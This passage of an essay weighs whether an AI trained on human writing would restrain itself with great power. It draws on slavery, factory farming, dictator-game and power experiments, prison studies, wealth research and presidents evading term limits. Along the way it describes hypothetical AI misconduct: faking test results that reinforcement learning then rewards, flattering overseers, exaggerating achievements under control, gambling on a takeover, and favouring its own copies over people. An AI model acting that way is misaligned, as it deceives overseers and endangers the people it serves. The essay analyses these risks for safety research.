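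Profit also made slavery worse. Owners whipped enslaved people to get more cotton picked. A child's market value gave owners a reason to feed the child, but just as much reason to sell the child. Between 1790 and 1860, owners and traders moved about a million enslaved people from the older states to the Deep South, breaking up families to do it.

In 1788 Britain's Parliament tried to improve the treatment of captives on slave ships by limiting how many a ship could carry for its size and offering the captain £100, and the surgeon £50, if no more than 2% died on the voyage. Deaths on British ships fell in the following years, but they had already been falling, and historians disagree about how much the rules contributed. Captains could presumably have kept more people alive before they were offered money to do so.

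Some slave owners acted on conscience. In 1776 Quakers in Pennsylvania and neighbouring colonies forbade their members to own slaves. In 1782 Virginia made it legal for owners to free people without special permission, and one of the richest planters, Robert Carter III, began freeing nearly 500 in 1791. Over about 25 years Virginians freed perhaps ten thousand. The state had almost 300,000 enslaved people in 1790, so the great majority of owners could have freed people but did not, including several who wrote eloquently about liberty.

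Slavery is evidence against the reassuring argument that most people would use great power tolerably. Slaveholders kept people alive, but worked them without pay for life and sold their children. Most slaveholders were not sadists, and many thought themselves kind. Unlike diplomats who break a rule, they acted with their society's approval and had internalised its norms, which permitted slavery.

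### How far slavery depended on seeing outsiders

Russian serfdom suggests that people can treat others as badly as American slaveholders did without first seeing them as a different kind of being. American slaveholders defended slavery with theories of racial inferiority. Russian nobles bought, sold and flogged peasants who shared their language, religion and appearance, though some nobles came to claim that they had white bones and the peasants black ones. Darya Saltykova, a Moscow noblewoman, tortured dozens of her serfs to death, and officials ignored complaints about her for years before Catherine the Great had her arrested.

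That claim suggests that the belief in difference can result from the power and help excuse it. American slaveholders' treatment of their own children also suggests this. Under a Virginia law of 1662 that other colonies copied, a child inherited the mother's status, so an owner who fathered a child with an enslaved woman also owned the child. Some owners freed these children, but many kept them as slaves or sold them.

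Outsiders still fared worse on the whole. Christians in medieval Europe gradually stopped enslaving one another but continued to enslave Muslims and pagans, and no European power shipped its own convicts across the Atlantic in conditions close to those of the slave trade. Seeing someone as an outsider makes cruelty easier, but people with enough power and something to gain can also be cruel to members of their own group.

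### Farmed animals

Humans' treatment of animals is closer to the imagined situation with a superhuman AI in one respect, because animals cannot organise, bargain or take revenge. People kill more than 80 billion land animals for food each year, most of them chickens, though hardly anyone involved hates chickens.

A farmer's interest in the flock does not protect each bird. When a farmer puts more hens in a cage, each may lay fewer eggs, but the cage produces more in total. Breeders have produced meat chickens that weigh over four times as much at eight weeks as a 1957 breed given the same feed, and many of the heavier birds have trouble walking. Hatcheries kill billions of male chicks from egg-laying breeds on their first day because they don't lay eggs and grow too slowly to be worth raising for meat.

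Laws have improved conditions for hens when voters or governments insisted. The European Union banned the barest cages from 2012. In 2008, 63% of California's voters supported a ban on cages too small for hens to spread their wings, although most of the eggs Californians bought at the time came from caged hens. People had enough sympathy for hens to pass the ban, but not enough to change what they bought when doing so cost them money and nobody was watching.

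The comparison is limited because many people sincerely believe that a chicken's suffering matters much less than a person's, and because chickens cannot argue against their treatment. But the same people may spend thousands of dollars on a sick dog and never think about the pigs they eat, though pigs are about as intelligent as dogs. Sympathy seems to depend heavily on whether people have a relationship with the animal. The pessimist worries that such harm requires little malice. An AI could treat people as farmers treat hens simply because it wanted something else more and saw no reason to look closely at how they were affected.

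### Whether an AI would see people as outsiders

A humanlike AI would have some reasons to count people as its own kind. It learned from writing in which "we" nearly always means human beings. It and people can talk to each other, unlike farmers and their hens. Post-training also rewards it for caring about the person it is talking to.

An AI trained on human writing would also have reasons not to feel close to people. That writing includes a century of stories in which humans and machines are enemies, and nearly everything people write about AI treats it as something other than a person. If the AI's character resembled ours, it might feel closer to its copies, which share its memories and situation, than to people who use it as a tool.

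How people justify their treatment of animals raises a further problem. They commonly say that humans matter more because they are human, or because they are cleverer and have richer inner lives. Nearly everything people have done fits both justifications, because until recently people knew of nothing cleverer than themselves, so a model could learn either one. The first would protect people from an AI that accepted it, but the second would let a cleverer AI justify treating people as people treat pigs.

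### How a rule becomes one's own

Whether an AI could inherit restraint depends on where people's restraint comes from. Small children mostly follow rules because adults react when they don't. Later they follow many of those rules even when they are alone, and feel guilty if they break them.

To explain this change, Steven Byrnes proposes that the human brain has innate rewards for certain social experiences, much as it has for sweet food. One is sympathy, which makes us feel good when someone we like is happy and bad when they suffer. The other is approval, which makes us feel good when people we respect think well of us. When a girl shares her toys and sees her father smile, her brain rewards her. After this has happened often enough, the thought of sharing brings some of the reward by itself. Eventually she feels pride or guilt even when she is alone, because she imagines the approval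 or disgust of someone she admires.

Byrnes's theory fits the cases above fairly well. A Norwegian diplomat in New York could be imagining what people in Oslo would think, and after two years may also be imagining what colleagues who park illegally would think. A planter wanted the respect of other planters, who also owned slaves. The theory also accounts for cruelty, because Byrnes thinks the sympathy reward reverses when people see someone as an enemy, making the enemy's pain pleasant. And because sympathy can hurt, people learn to avoid thinking about whatever triggers it, which may be why few meat-eaters want to visit a slaughterhouse.

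If children learn to behave decently because others approve when they do, approval stops restraining a ruler whose courtiers smile whatever he does. He could then become corrupt without any separate instinct for corruption.

Scientists have not identified the brain circuits that the theory requires, and *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) describes several competing accounts. Some researchers think norms require an intrinsic motive to follow and enforce them, while others emphasise people's ability to share intentions. Others think ordinary learning is enough, or that people acquire their sense of norms from their culture, much as they learn to read.

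### Whether text can pass on the motive

Knowing about guilt does not make a person feel it. Some psychopaths can explain why an act is wrong and predict who will be upset, and then do it anyway. A language model trained on more writing about guilt than any person has read may likewise not feel it.

Optimists can reply that in a model fresh from pretraining, knowledge of how decent people behave produces the model's behaviour, whereas a psychopath's knowledge of this has little to do with how he behaves. If whatever the network uses to write an ashamed man's diary is also active when the model works as an assistant, and makes it less likely to cheat, then it functions as a motive, whether or not the model feels anything.

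According to Byrnes, a person's innate rewards keep operating for life. A clerk who notices a way to falsify the accounts imagines being found out and feels ashamed, which makes her a little less likely to consider it next time. A model may start with a good copy of her scruples, but its further training has no equivalent of the shame that renews them. If the model fakes a test result and the fake passes, reinforcement learning makes it more likely to fake one again.

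Developers could try to supply one by rewarding approval. Training on people's preferences already does this crudely, but the people giving approval can see only part of what the model did, so the training can also teach it to flatter them. The girl in Byrnes's account has a more useful reward, because her brain responds to what she believes her father would think if he knew everything.

Theories differ on where people's sense of norms comes from, and the answer affects whether an AI could acquire one. If people learn it from their culture, or build it with the same general learning they use for everything else, a system that learns from human culture may be able to acquire a real sense of norms. If norms rest on innate rewards, a system trained on text alone would learn the conduct without the rewards that sustain it. *In Search of Machine Normativity* adds that machine norms might work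 differently from human ones, so looking for human capacities in a model could miss them.

Watching models behave well is not enough to decide between these possibilities. Groups of models can settle on shared conventions, but *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) argues that researchers have to isolate the mechanisms behind a norm before they can say how it arose. For example, people may go along with a majority because it is probably right or because they want to fit in. Bito (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, separated these two motives in models and began examining the models' internal activity to see whether the motives differ there too. Neither motive quite produces the kind of norm that the reassuring argument needs, since the honest diplomats kept paying for parking while their colleagues did not. A more direct test would be to reward a model for breaking a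 norm throughout a long course of training and see whether the norm survives.

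## Laboratory experiments on power and restraint

Slaveholders and diplomats lived for years among people who approved of what they did, so it is hard to tell how much of their conduct came from their own motives. An experimenter can choose people at random, give them some power over a stranger, and vary one thing at a time. None of these people sought the power, so selection can't explain what they do with it.

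### Dividing money with a stranger

In the dictator game, an experimenter gives one participant (the dictator) some money, and the dictator decides how much to pass to another participant, who has no say. Neither learns who the other is, so a purely selfish dictator would keep everything. In a 2011 meta-analysis, Christoph Engel combined results from more than 600 versions of the game. On average, dictators gave away 28% of the money. About 36% gave nothing, 17% split it equally and 5% gave it all away. These averages are rough because the experiments' procedures varied. In some, everybody made a dictator's decision and only half of the decisions counted. Grech and colleagues found that such differences affect how much people give.

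Most of these dictators were anonymous to the recipient but not to the experimenter. Hoffman, McCabe and colleagues (1991), in *Preferences, Property Rights and Anonymity in Bargaining Games*, suspected that some people gave money to avoid looking greedy to the experimenter or in the hope of being invited to later experiments. To rule this out, they handed out unmarked envelopes, most of which contained ten one-dollar bills and ten blank slips of paper. Each dictator opened an envelope inside a cardboard box, kept any ten of the twenty pieces of paper and returned the rest, so every returned envelope was equally thick. A few envelopes had contained only blank slips, so a recipient who got nothing could not be sure that anyone had been selfish.

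Two-thirds of the dictators now gave nothing, and 84% gave at most $1. Two of the 36 split the money equally, and one gave $9. A follow-up tested four levels of anonymity. According to EconPort's *Social Distance and Other-Regarding Behaviors in Dictator Games*, people gave more as their choices became easier to trace, although most differences between one level and the next were not statistically significant. Hoffman, McCabe and Smith (1999), in *Social Distance and Other-Regarding Behavior in Dictator Games*, reported that over 60% of dictators in the follow-up's most anonymous games kept everything.

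Even these dictators knew that they were in an experiment, so Jeffrey Winking and Nicholas Mizer ran a version in Las Vegas on people who did not know. *Are All Dictator Game Results Artifacts?* describes how a stranger approached somebody waiting alone at a bus stop, claimed to be late for a ride to the airport and gave them $20 in casino chips. A second stranger, also working for the researchers, stood nearby on the phone. Nobody shared the chips with the second stranger, according to the abstract that Decision Science News published.

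People in a Dutch city behaved better in a similar test. Researchers gave them the chance to keep an envelope of money meant for somebody else, and half returned it, again without knowing about the experiment. This may be because the people in Las Vegas thought of the chips as their own, while the Dutch knew the money belonged to someone else.

### When dictators can take

In the laboratory, it also matters whose money it is. In *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, List (2007) gave two students $5 each and gave one of them, the dictator, another $5 to divide. In some sessions, the dictator could also take money from the other student. In one of these, both students had first earned their money by sorting mail for half an hour.

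| What the dictator could do | Dictators who gave something | Average amount given |
|---|---|---|
| Give up to $5 | 71% | $1.33 |
| Give up to $5 or take $1 | 35% | $0.33 |
| Give up to $5 or take up to $5 | 10% | −$2.48 |
| Give up to $5 or take up to $5, after both had earned their money | 6% | −$1.00 |

Nicholas Bardsley had already found that people give less when they can also take. Engel's meta-analysis did not detect this effect, but *The effects of the take-option in dictator-game experiments* (Zhang and Ortmann, 2014) repeated the analysis, treated the relevant studies differently and found a substantial effect.

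A student who wants the other player to have an extra dollar should want this whether or not taking is possible. List suggests that people instead use the available choices to work out what is expected of them. Giving nothing is the meanest thing a dictator can do in the ordinary game, but it seems moderate when the dictator could have taken $5. Power adds worse options in the same way, so a ruler who could have killed a whole village may feel merciful for burning it down instead. This is a reason to doubt that human decency would survive a great increase in power.

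Dictators did show some reluctance to take, however. When both students had earned their money, 66% of dictators neither gave nor took, and only 28% took anything. Other experiments suggest that people dislike taking more than they enjoy giving. When a dictator has to take more to reach the same final division, the recipient tends to end up with more. This reluctance resembles an inhibition, but List used the usual procedures instead of sealed envelopes, so some of his dictators may have held back because the experimenter could see their choices.

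Sympathy also affects giving once the recipient is no longer anonymous. Iris Bohnet and Bruno Frey let dictators see the recipients and learn something about them. The average gift rose to 52% of the money, and about 40% of dictators gave away more than half. The recipients couldn't identify the dictators, so the dictators could not have been protecting their reputation with them.

When experiments remove concern for reputation as far as possible, about a third of people still give a stranger something, though usually very little. More people leave a stranger's earnings alone, and many are generous to someone they have seen. These results offer some support for the argument that human motives would make a powerful AI safe, but they suggest that such an AI would treat people better if it saw them as individuals with possessions. A system that governs millions of people through statistics might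 rarely see them that way.

### Giving people more power

The dictator game gives everyone the same power. To find out whether more power makes people behave worse, an experimenter has to vary it.

In 1972, David Kipnis ran an experiment in which 28 business students supervised workers they couldn't see. Half could offer raises, cut pay or transfer workers, while the rest could only persuade. The workers didn't exist, and Kipnis had arranged their output in advance so that all the supervisors saw equally good work. The powerful supervisors made 198 attempts to influence their workers and relied on persuasion in only 16% of them. This is less damning than it sounds, because people would be expected to use the tools they had, and the other supervisors had no alternative to persuasion.

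Supervisors with power rated their workers lower than supervisors without it did. Those without power were almost three times as likely to attribute the workers' efforts to the workers' own motivation. When asked whether they would like to meet a worker for a coffee or a coke, 11 of the 14 supervisors without power (79%) said yes, compared with 5 of the 14 with power (35%).

A supervisor who keeps offering raises may conclude that the worker works because of them. Kipnis's supervisors were wrong about this, because the output would have been the same whatever they did. The mistake requires only a habit of explaining events by one's own actions, not the evolved brain circuits that Yudkowsky blamed for corruption, so an AI that manages people could easily make it too.

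Kipnis's result rests on very few people. In an undergraduate thesis, *Replication of Kipnis' "Does Power Corrupt?"*, MacLellan (2013) could find no earlier replication and ran a small pilot. Supervisors with power used it in only one of sixteen attempts, and their opinions of the workers did not obviously differ from those of other supervisors. The pilot was too small to refute Kipnis, but MacLellan suggested that open use of power might have become less acceptable since 1972.

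Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015) ran two larger experiments with real money, reported in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*. In the first, they randomly divided 478 Swiss business students into leaders and followers. Each of the 162 leaders could leave everyone's pay as it was, give up a little to help the followers, or gain at the followers' expense. Some leaders had one follower and others had three. Some also had a fourth option that paid the leader much more and left the followers much worse off overall. Whenever a leader took money, the followers together lost six points for every five the leader gained. The table gives the estimated probability that a leader would choose one of the harmful options.

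| | One follower | Three followers |
|---|---|---|
| Three options | 39% | 61% |
| Four options | 59% | 78% |

The leaders had not sought the position and could not lose it, so neither selection nor the pressure of office explains why so many of them harmed followers who were sitting in the same room.

In the second experiment, 168 leaders each made fifteen decisions, which gave their behavior time to change. Before the game, participants said in a poll what a responsible leader would do. Only 3% endorsed the harmful option, and the experimenters announced the results to everyone. The game had three stages of five decisions. Randomly chosen leaders gained two more followers in the second stage and the fourth option in the third. Among leaders who had not endorsed the harmful option in the poll, 47% of those with little power never chose a harmful option in the last two stages, compared with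 19% of those with more power.

Bendahan and colleagues concluded that power corrupts, and they suggested that it makes breaking a norm less painful. Their payments allow a simpler explanation. At first, a leader could gain 50 points by taking 60 from a single follower. With three followers, the same gain cost each follower only 20 points. The fourth option then offered 150 points for taking 60 from each of the three, so the leader earned three times as much for doing the same harm to each person. A leader whose reluctance to take 60 points from someone was worth 80 points would turn down a gain of 50 and accept a gain of 150. In terms of Carlsmith's framework, the prize has grown and the inhibition may not have changed at all. (A leader who felt three times as bad about three victims would still refuse.)

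The timing fits this explanation. The estimated chance that a powerful leader would choose a harmful option in all five rounds rose only from 20% to 25% when the leader gained followers, a change that narrowly missed statistical significance. It then rose to 39% when the more profitable option appeared. Leaders who stayed at the lowest level of power had complete control over one follower for all fifteen rounds, and their behaviour did not get worse, with corresponding figures of 14%, 13% and 15%. If unchecked power alone corrupts people, it takes longer than one session to do so.

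### Who behaves worse

If power mainly reveals what people already want, some people will abuse it much more than others. DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues tested this in *Does power corrupt or enable?* (2012), using a survey of 173 working adults and an experiment on 102 students. They measured each person's moral identity, meaning how important traits such as fairness and compassion were to their self-image. In the experiment, some students wrote about a time they had felt powerful, and others wrote about an ordinary day. Each student could then take up to ten points from a shared pool. Taking more points improved a student's chance of winning a $100 prize, but everyone would lose if the pool ran out.

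Students who wrote about an ordinary day took about 6.5 points whatever their moral identity. Among those who wrote about power, students with a weak moral identity took about 7.5 and those with a strong one about 5.5, so thinking about power made the first group more selfish and the second less so. The survey found a similar pattern for selfish behaviour at work. In a 2001 experiment by Serena Chen and colleagues, which MacLellan describes, people who tended to think of relationships as exchanges used power to give an absent partner more of the work, while people who felt responsible for others' needs took on more of it themselves.

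These results are the best experimental support for the idea that a developer could make a powerful AI safe by giving it a good character. But Bendahan and colleagues found that character gave less protection when the power was real. Leaders who scored high on an honesty questionnaire chose the harmful options less often at the start, yet gaining power did not affect them detectably less than it affected other leaders. The two studies measured different traits, so they don't flatly contradict each other. Writing an essay about power is also very different from having it, and participants may guess how the researcher expects someone who feels powerful to behave. Bendahan's experiment is the better guide to what people do when they can profit from power. It suggests that people of decent character behave better at first, but that their character may not stop power from making them behave worse.

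In Bendahan's experiment, gaining power increased harmful choices more than twice as strongly in leaders with high testosterone as in those with low testosterone. An AI has no hormones, but this is only slightly reassuring, because power also made leaders with low testosterone behave worse.

In *Being the boss*, a study outside the laboratory, researchers prompted people to feel powerful on some working days and not on others. Participants reported treating their colleagues more abusively on the powerful days. They also felt that colleagues had been ruder to them, so part of the reported abuse may have been retaliation. But in the experiments in *Powerlessness Also Corrupts*, people with less power told more lies to promote themselves. An AI under close human control might therefore have a motive to exaggerate its achievements, and giving it more freedom could remove that motive.

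### Power and empathy

If powerful people stop noticing how others feel, even strong sympathy will not restrain them. In a 2006 paper, Adam Galinsky and colleagues argued that power makes people worse at seeing things from another person's point of view. They asked some of 57 students to write about a time when they had power over somebody, and the others about a time when somebody had power over them. Each student then drew a capital E on their own forehead, which could face the right way either for an observer or for the student, in which case it looked backwards to everyone else. About 33% of the students who had written about having power drew it backwards to others, compared with 12% of the rest.

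The effect has not held up well. In 2016, Many Labs 3, a project led by Charles Ebersole, repeated one of the paper's experiments with around 3,000 participants, made up of students at twenty universities and a group of people online. It found practically no difference between people who felt powerful and people who did not. In 2015, Judith Hall, Marianne Schmid Mast and Ioana Latu pooled research on how accurately people read one another's feelings and characters. The results varied a great deal, but on average people of higher rank were no worse at it. MacLellan also mentions an experiment in which students playing professors remembered more about an exchange of emails than those playing students did.

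Power may still make people care less about others' feelings, even when they recognise them. *Notes on the Psychology of Power* quotes researchers who say that feeling powerful makes people less sensitive to social disapproval. If Byrnes is right that people learn norms through approval, this would be a serious loss. But many of the experiments behind such claims used small groups and had people imagine or remember having power, as Galinsky's did, so they need the same kind of large replication. *Interpersonal Power*, a review of the field, notes that power's effects are not always negative.

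There is better evidence that people feel less for outsiders. In a 2010 brain-imaging study, Grit Hein, Tania Singer and colleagues had 16 male football fans watch another man receive painful electric shocks. The fans could take half of his pain themselves, and they did so more often when he supported their own team than when he supported a rival. Activity in a brain region linked to reward predicted refusal to help rivals. This fits Byrnes's suggestion that sympathy reverses towards enemies, although 16 people is a very small sample.

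In 2014, Daniel Balliet and colleagues pooled 212 results on cooperation. People cooperated more with members of their own group, by a modest margin of about a third of a standard deviation. The difference was smaller in games where the other person couldn't affect the participant's earnings. People mostly favoured their own group rather than going out of their way to hurt the other one. Favouritism can still be disastrous for outsiders if the favoured group controls everything.

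The boundary between insiders and outsiders can move quickly. Mark Levine and colleagues had Manchester United fans answer questions about their team and then walk past a runner who fell and seemed to hurt himself. Most helped if he wore a United shirt, but few did if he wore a Liverpool shirt or a plain one. When the questions were about being a football fan in general, participants helped the man in the Liverpool shirt nearly as often as the man in the United shirt, but still seldom helped the man in the plain shirt. A humanlike AI might likewise treat people much better if its training led it to think of humans and AIs as one group. But the experiment also suggests that a small change might lead it to stop seeing them that way.

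### The prison studies

In the most famous experiment on power, in August 1971, the Stanford psychologist Philip Zimbardo turned a university basement into a mock prison and randomly assigned 24 students to be guards or prisoners. Scientific American's *When Power Turns Toxic* gives the usual account, in which the guards quickly became abusive and the researchers had to stop the experiment. The guards made prisoners do push-ups, stopped them from using the toilet and forced them to sleep on concrete. Zimbardo had planned to run the experiment for two weeks, but it lasted six days. He concluded that an ordinary person can become cruel just by being given the role of a guard.

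The French researcher Thibault Le Texier studied the archived recordings and papers and published a very different account in 2019. Zimbardo's team had told the guards what kind of atmosphere to create and had supplied many of the rules and punishments. Some of these came from a mock prison that a student, David Jaffe, had run earlier. Jaffe served as warden in the Stanford experiment and was recorded urging a reluctant guard to be tougher. The guards believed they were helping the researchers study the prisoners and did not realise they were subjects too. Zimbardo replied that nobody had ordered the particular cruelties and that some guards went well beyond what anyone had asked for.

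The guards in Zimbardo's Stanford prison experiment followed their employer's suggestions, so their behaviour cannot show that power corrupts people by itself. They also behaved very differently from one another. By Zimbardo's own account, only about a third were cruel, and some did small favours for the prisoners. The students who volunteered may not have been typical either, and choosing the guards from among them by lot would not correct for that. In 2007 Thomas Carnahan and Sam McFarland placed two versions of Zimbardo's newspaper advertisement, one of which left out the words "of prison life". The people who answered the prison version scored higher on aggressiveness, narcissism and Machiavellianism and lower on empathy.

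Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher set up another mock prison with the BBC in December 2001, and this time the organisers did not tell the guards how to behave. The five guards were uneasy about their authority and never agreed on how to use it. The ten prisoners grew more united, and on the sixth day some of them broke out and ended the guards' rule. Prisoners and guards then agreed to live as a commune of equals. But the commune had no way to deal with members who broke its rules, and within two days some participants were planning to take over as new and much harsher guards. The researchers then stopped the study.

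Zimbardo objected that participants in a television programme perform for the cameras. Some of the guards worried about how they would look to viewers, so the study is a poor test of unchecked power. It is better evidence that a role doesn't automatically turn people into tyrants, and that people who have just overthrown one set of guards may want another when their new arrangements fail.

The Stanford experiment still supports the narrower conclusion that some ordinary students will mistreat others when a respected authority tells them it serves a worthwhile purpose. A humanlike AI's instructions would therefore matter as much as its power. A model that has learned to cooperate with researchers might play a brutal guard because it infers that someone wants it to.

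### Selection, disclosure or change

In experiments that assigned power at random, many leaders enriched themselves at their followers' expense, which shows that people can misuse power without having been selected for it. Selection can still make misuse worse. *Allure of Power* (2025) describes an experiment in which people could pay to control a partner's outcome. Many valued power for its own sake, though they differed in how much they would pay and which features of power they wanted. Where power is for sale, the people who want it most will tend to end up with it. An AI could gain power without buying it, but a language model still learns from the writing of people who would have paid for power.

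The experiments mostly support the view that power discloses people's existing motives rather than corrupting them. List's students took money as soon as they were allowed to, in a single decision that gave power no time to corrupt them. Bendahan's leaders took more when taking became more profitable, and the more honest ones behaved better at first. In DeCelles's experiment, feeling powerful made people act more in line with the values they had already reported. All of these results can be explained without a new motive. A model that imitated List's students would have the same dormant willingness to take, and a developer who tested it only without the option of taking would see it give in 71% of cases.

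The evidence that power changes people is weaker. The supervisors in Kipnis's experiment did come to think less of their workers, but each group had only 14 people, and the research on power and perspective-taking has replicated poorly. Corruption outside the laboratory might take years of flattery, habit and isolation, which no ethics committee would let an experimenter impose.

The sums were also tiny compared with what a ruler can gain. Leaders in Bendahan's second experiment earned an average of $59, which is good pay for a student's afternoon but little else. In *Paying £1 or nothing in dictator games*, Brañas-Garza, Espín and Jorrat (2024) had 1,195 people divide £1. Average giving did not differ significantly between people who received real money, people with a one-in-ten chance of receiving it and people who knew that the money was imaginary. A person who gives 30p to a stranger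 has therefore shown little more than a person who only says that they would.

Like the parking study, these experiments can't show whether temptation or inhibition grows faster as the stakes rise. Unlike a ruler with lasting control, every participant also knew that the session would end, that the experimenter could stop it, and that they would return to ordinary life, with its laws and acquaintances.

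## Whether human desires run out: evidence on wealth, status and office

Optimists think people want most things only up to a point, so they expect even a prize as large as a country to tempt people less than one might fear. Someone with a good house has little reason to risk it for a palace, and a humanlike AI that was already comfortable would have little reason to gamble everything on a takeover.

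In his exchange with Matthew Barnett about imitators, Vasco Grilo doubted that a random person given $10 million would take big risks to turn it into $10 trillion, even though $10 trillion would greatly help them gain control over humanity. He argued that they could do more for themselves, their family and their friends by investing the money in index funds. For the same reason, he expected a good imitator to stop seeking new capabilities at some point.

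Barnett agreed that this attitude would keep an imitator from taking very large risks, but thought that plenty of people want much more than they have. Grilo answered that very few would want $10 trillion without the broad consent of others. Neither had any data, but Barnett accepted that the share might be under half, if people could keep and spend the money, and would have been surprised by a figure below 10%.

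Grilo and Barnett were partly talking about different things. Grilo described a gamble, while Barnett described a fortune that someone could take safely, so a sensible person could refuse the first and still take the second.

The table supposes that a person who cares only about money has $10 million and can try for $10 trillion, but would be left with $10,000 if they failed. Whether the gamble is worth taking depends on how quickly extra money becomes less valuable to them.

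| Value of extra money to this person | Chance of success that justifies the gamble |
|---|---|
| Every dollar is worth as much as the last | 1 in a million |
| Every doubling is worth as much as the last | 1 in 3 |
| Nothing above $10 million is worth anything | None is high enough |

Only the person in the last row has had enough. But the person in the second row would also keep the $10 million in practice, because no investment or crime offers a one-in-three chance of $10 trillion. So when rich people buy index funds, we can't tell whether they have had enough or would gamble for more if they were offered a chance that good.

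Barnett also argued that agents like the one in the first row are less dangerous than they seem, because they keep betting everything until they lose it. Suppose such an agent repeatedly takes a bet with an even chance of tripling its wealth or losing it all. Each bet increases its wealth on average, but after ten bets there is only about one chance in a thousand that it has anything left. The argument is less reassuring if thousands of AIs make such bets, since a few will probably keep winning.

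### Wealth and happiness

Matthew Killingsworth's *Experienced well-being rises with income* (2021) found that happiness rose in proportion to the logarithm of income, as steeply for high earners as for low earners. On that pattern, going from $50,000 to $100,000 brings the same gain as going from $200,000 to $400,000. The study used 1.7 million reports from 33,391 employed American adults, who recorded how they felt during ordinary life. Its results contradicted a 2010 finding by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton that day-to-day happiness stops rising at an income of about $75,000 a year, which would have meant that most people in rich countries were close to having enough.

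Kahneman and Killingsworth then reanalysed the data together, and Killingsworth described the result in Nautilus' *Does More Money Make Us Happier?* Among the least happy people, happiness stopped rising at an income of about $100,000, but for the other 80 to 85% it kept rising. Each 10% increase in income went with the same rise in happiness at every income level, as in the second row of the table.

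Killingsworth had good data only for incomes up to about $500,000 a year, so he compared his sample with two groups from older studies, millionaires around the world and people on the Forbes list of the wealthiest Americans. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can Money Buy Happiness for Millionaires?*, people on low incomes rated their life satisfaction just above 4 out of 7, and the wealthiest groups rated theirs close to 6. The gap between the wealthy and middle earners was nearly three times the gap between middle and low earners. Killingsworth stressed that this doesn't prove money causes happiness.

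The size of that gap is doubtful, because he was comparing answers from separate surveys, taken decades apart in one case. *Happiness of the Very Wealthy* (Diener, Horwitz and Emmons, 1985), the original study of the Forbes list, compared 49 rich respondents with 62 people from the same areas and found the rich only modestly happier. All the studies found that the very rich are happier on average, and none found an income or fortune beyond which happiness stops rising for most people.

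Extra wealth brings millionaires very little extra happiness. Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues (2018), in *The Amount and Source of Millionaires' Wealth (Moderately) Predict Their Happiness*, analysed two surveys, each of more than 2,000 millionaires in 17 countries. Only those with more than about $8 million in one survey, or $10 million in the other, were happier than the least wealthy millionaires. In the second survey, average happiness across wealth groups ranged only from 7.72 to 8.03 out of 10.

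The second survey also asked everyone who had rated their happiness below 10 how much more wealth would make them one point happier. The most common answer, from 37%, was that no increase would. Another 22% said they would need to double their wealth, and 18% said they would need 50% more. The survey then asked those who had rated themselves 8 or lower and thought money could help how much wealth would take them to 10. The most common answer, from 27%, was ten times what they had.

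These answers hardly differed between richer and poorer millionaires. Someone with $1 million who thinks $10 million would make life perfect may therefore want $100 million once they have $10 million, although the survey did not follow anyone over time. Donnelly and colleagues point out that an answer of "no increase" could mean either that a person had enough or that money couldn't fix what was wrong. So at most about a third of these millionaires had enough, as Grilo's argument requires.

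It is easy to say that ten times as much money would be nice, and few of these people were risking their fortunes to get it. The research on happiness therefore supports Grilo about the gamble, because people with a lot usually have good reason to protect it. It also supports Barnett about the desire, because most of them would still like more.

Killingsworth explained the desire for money partly in terms of control. He told CBS News that richer people have more control over their lives, and that he suspected this went much deeper than buying more things. If control is a large part of why people want money, a humanlike AI might care little about luxuries and still want power, which gives control directly.

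People's appetites also run out for reasons that an AI wouldn't share. A person can eat only so many dinners and has only a few decades to spend $10 million. An AI could run for as long as it had hardware, and there could be a million copies of it. If each copy wanted for itself what satisfies one person, together they would want a million times as much.

### Rank

A town can have enough food to satisfy everyone, but only one person in it can be the richest. If ten people each want to be the richest, nine will be disappointed however wealthy they all become. Economists call such goods positional because their value depends on how much of them other people have.

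A desire for rank can run out in one sense, since nobody can rise above first place, but whoever gets there still needs everyone else to stay below. A ruler who has all the palaces he wants can ignore a neighbour who builds one, but a ruler who wants the *best* palace may feel he has to stop the construction or knock the new palace down.

This matters for bargains between AIs, or between an AI and people. If both sides need a modest amount of energy and land, they can divide a large supply and both be almost completely satisfied. But if both want to be the most important, abundance gives them no reason to stop fighting, because only one of them can be.

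Donnelly and colleagues suggest that status might be one reason great wealth makes millionaires happier, although their surveys could not test this. Status would also help explain why millionaires at every level of wealth wanted similar multiples of what they had, since a person who moves to a richer neighbourhood has richer neighbours to compare themselves with.

Most people satisfy their wish for status without fighting over one prize, because they compete in many different fields and, within each, compare themselves mainly with people they know. The best baker in a small town can be content even though thousands of bakers elsewhere are better. A humanlike AI might be equally content with a reputation for good work. It would be harder to satisfy if it compared itself only with two or three rival systems, or if it learned from the minority of people who can't bear to come second.

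### Presidents at the end of their terms

By the end of a final term, a president has usually had several years of power, fame and attention. If the desire for power faded once satisfied, as hunger does, most presidents would be ready to leave.

Versteeg, Horley and colleagues (2020), in *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, surveyed what happened when presidents in 106 countries reached their term limits after 2000. About a third tried to stay in office, and outside the strongest democracies about half did. Two-thirds of the sixty attempts succeeded. None of these presidents ignored the constitution outright. Most tried to amend it, while others wrote a new one, asked friendly judges to reinterpret the limit, delayed elections or installed a successor they hoped to control.

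Presidents seem to have based their requests on what they thought they could get. All sixteen proposals to abolish term limits succeeded, but eleven of the fifteen proposals to add just one term failed. Versteeg and colleagues think this is because powerful presidents ask for more. If so, some presidents who asked for one more term would have asked for unlimited terms had they been stronger.

The survey probably undercounts the presidents who wanted to stay in office, because it counts only those who tried. Jerry Rawlings of Ghana admitted that he had wanted to stay but never tried because he knew he would fail. This makes it hard to tell presidents who were unwilling to stay from those who were unable. Popular resistance stopped most of the failed attempts. Courts seldom stopped a president and more often helped him stay.

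Some presidents who won an extension then sought another. Álvaro Uribe of Colombia had the constitution amended so that he could serve a second term, then tried for a third, which the Constitutional Court blocked. Yoweri Museveni took power in Uganda in 1986 and blamed Africa's problems on "leaders who want to overstay in power". Uganda's parliament removed the term limit in 2005 and the age limit in 2017, and Museveni was still president at 81 (Grothe and Vaughan, 2026). In *Overstaying Their Welcome*, a report for the democracy organisation Freedom House, Grothe and Vaughan counted at least 36 countries whose current heads of state had changed such rules or benefited from changes to them.

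Presidents are poor evidence about ordinary people, because those who become president want power much more than most people do. Some also have reasons to stay in office other than enjoying power. A president who has stolen money or jailed opponents may expect prison after leaving, a pressure that comes from having held office. Others may sincerely think the country needs them. In Rwanda, 3.6 million people signed petitions to allow Paul Kagame another term, although it is hard to know how freely they signed in a country with so little opposition.

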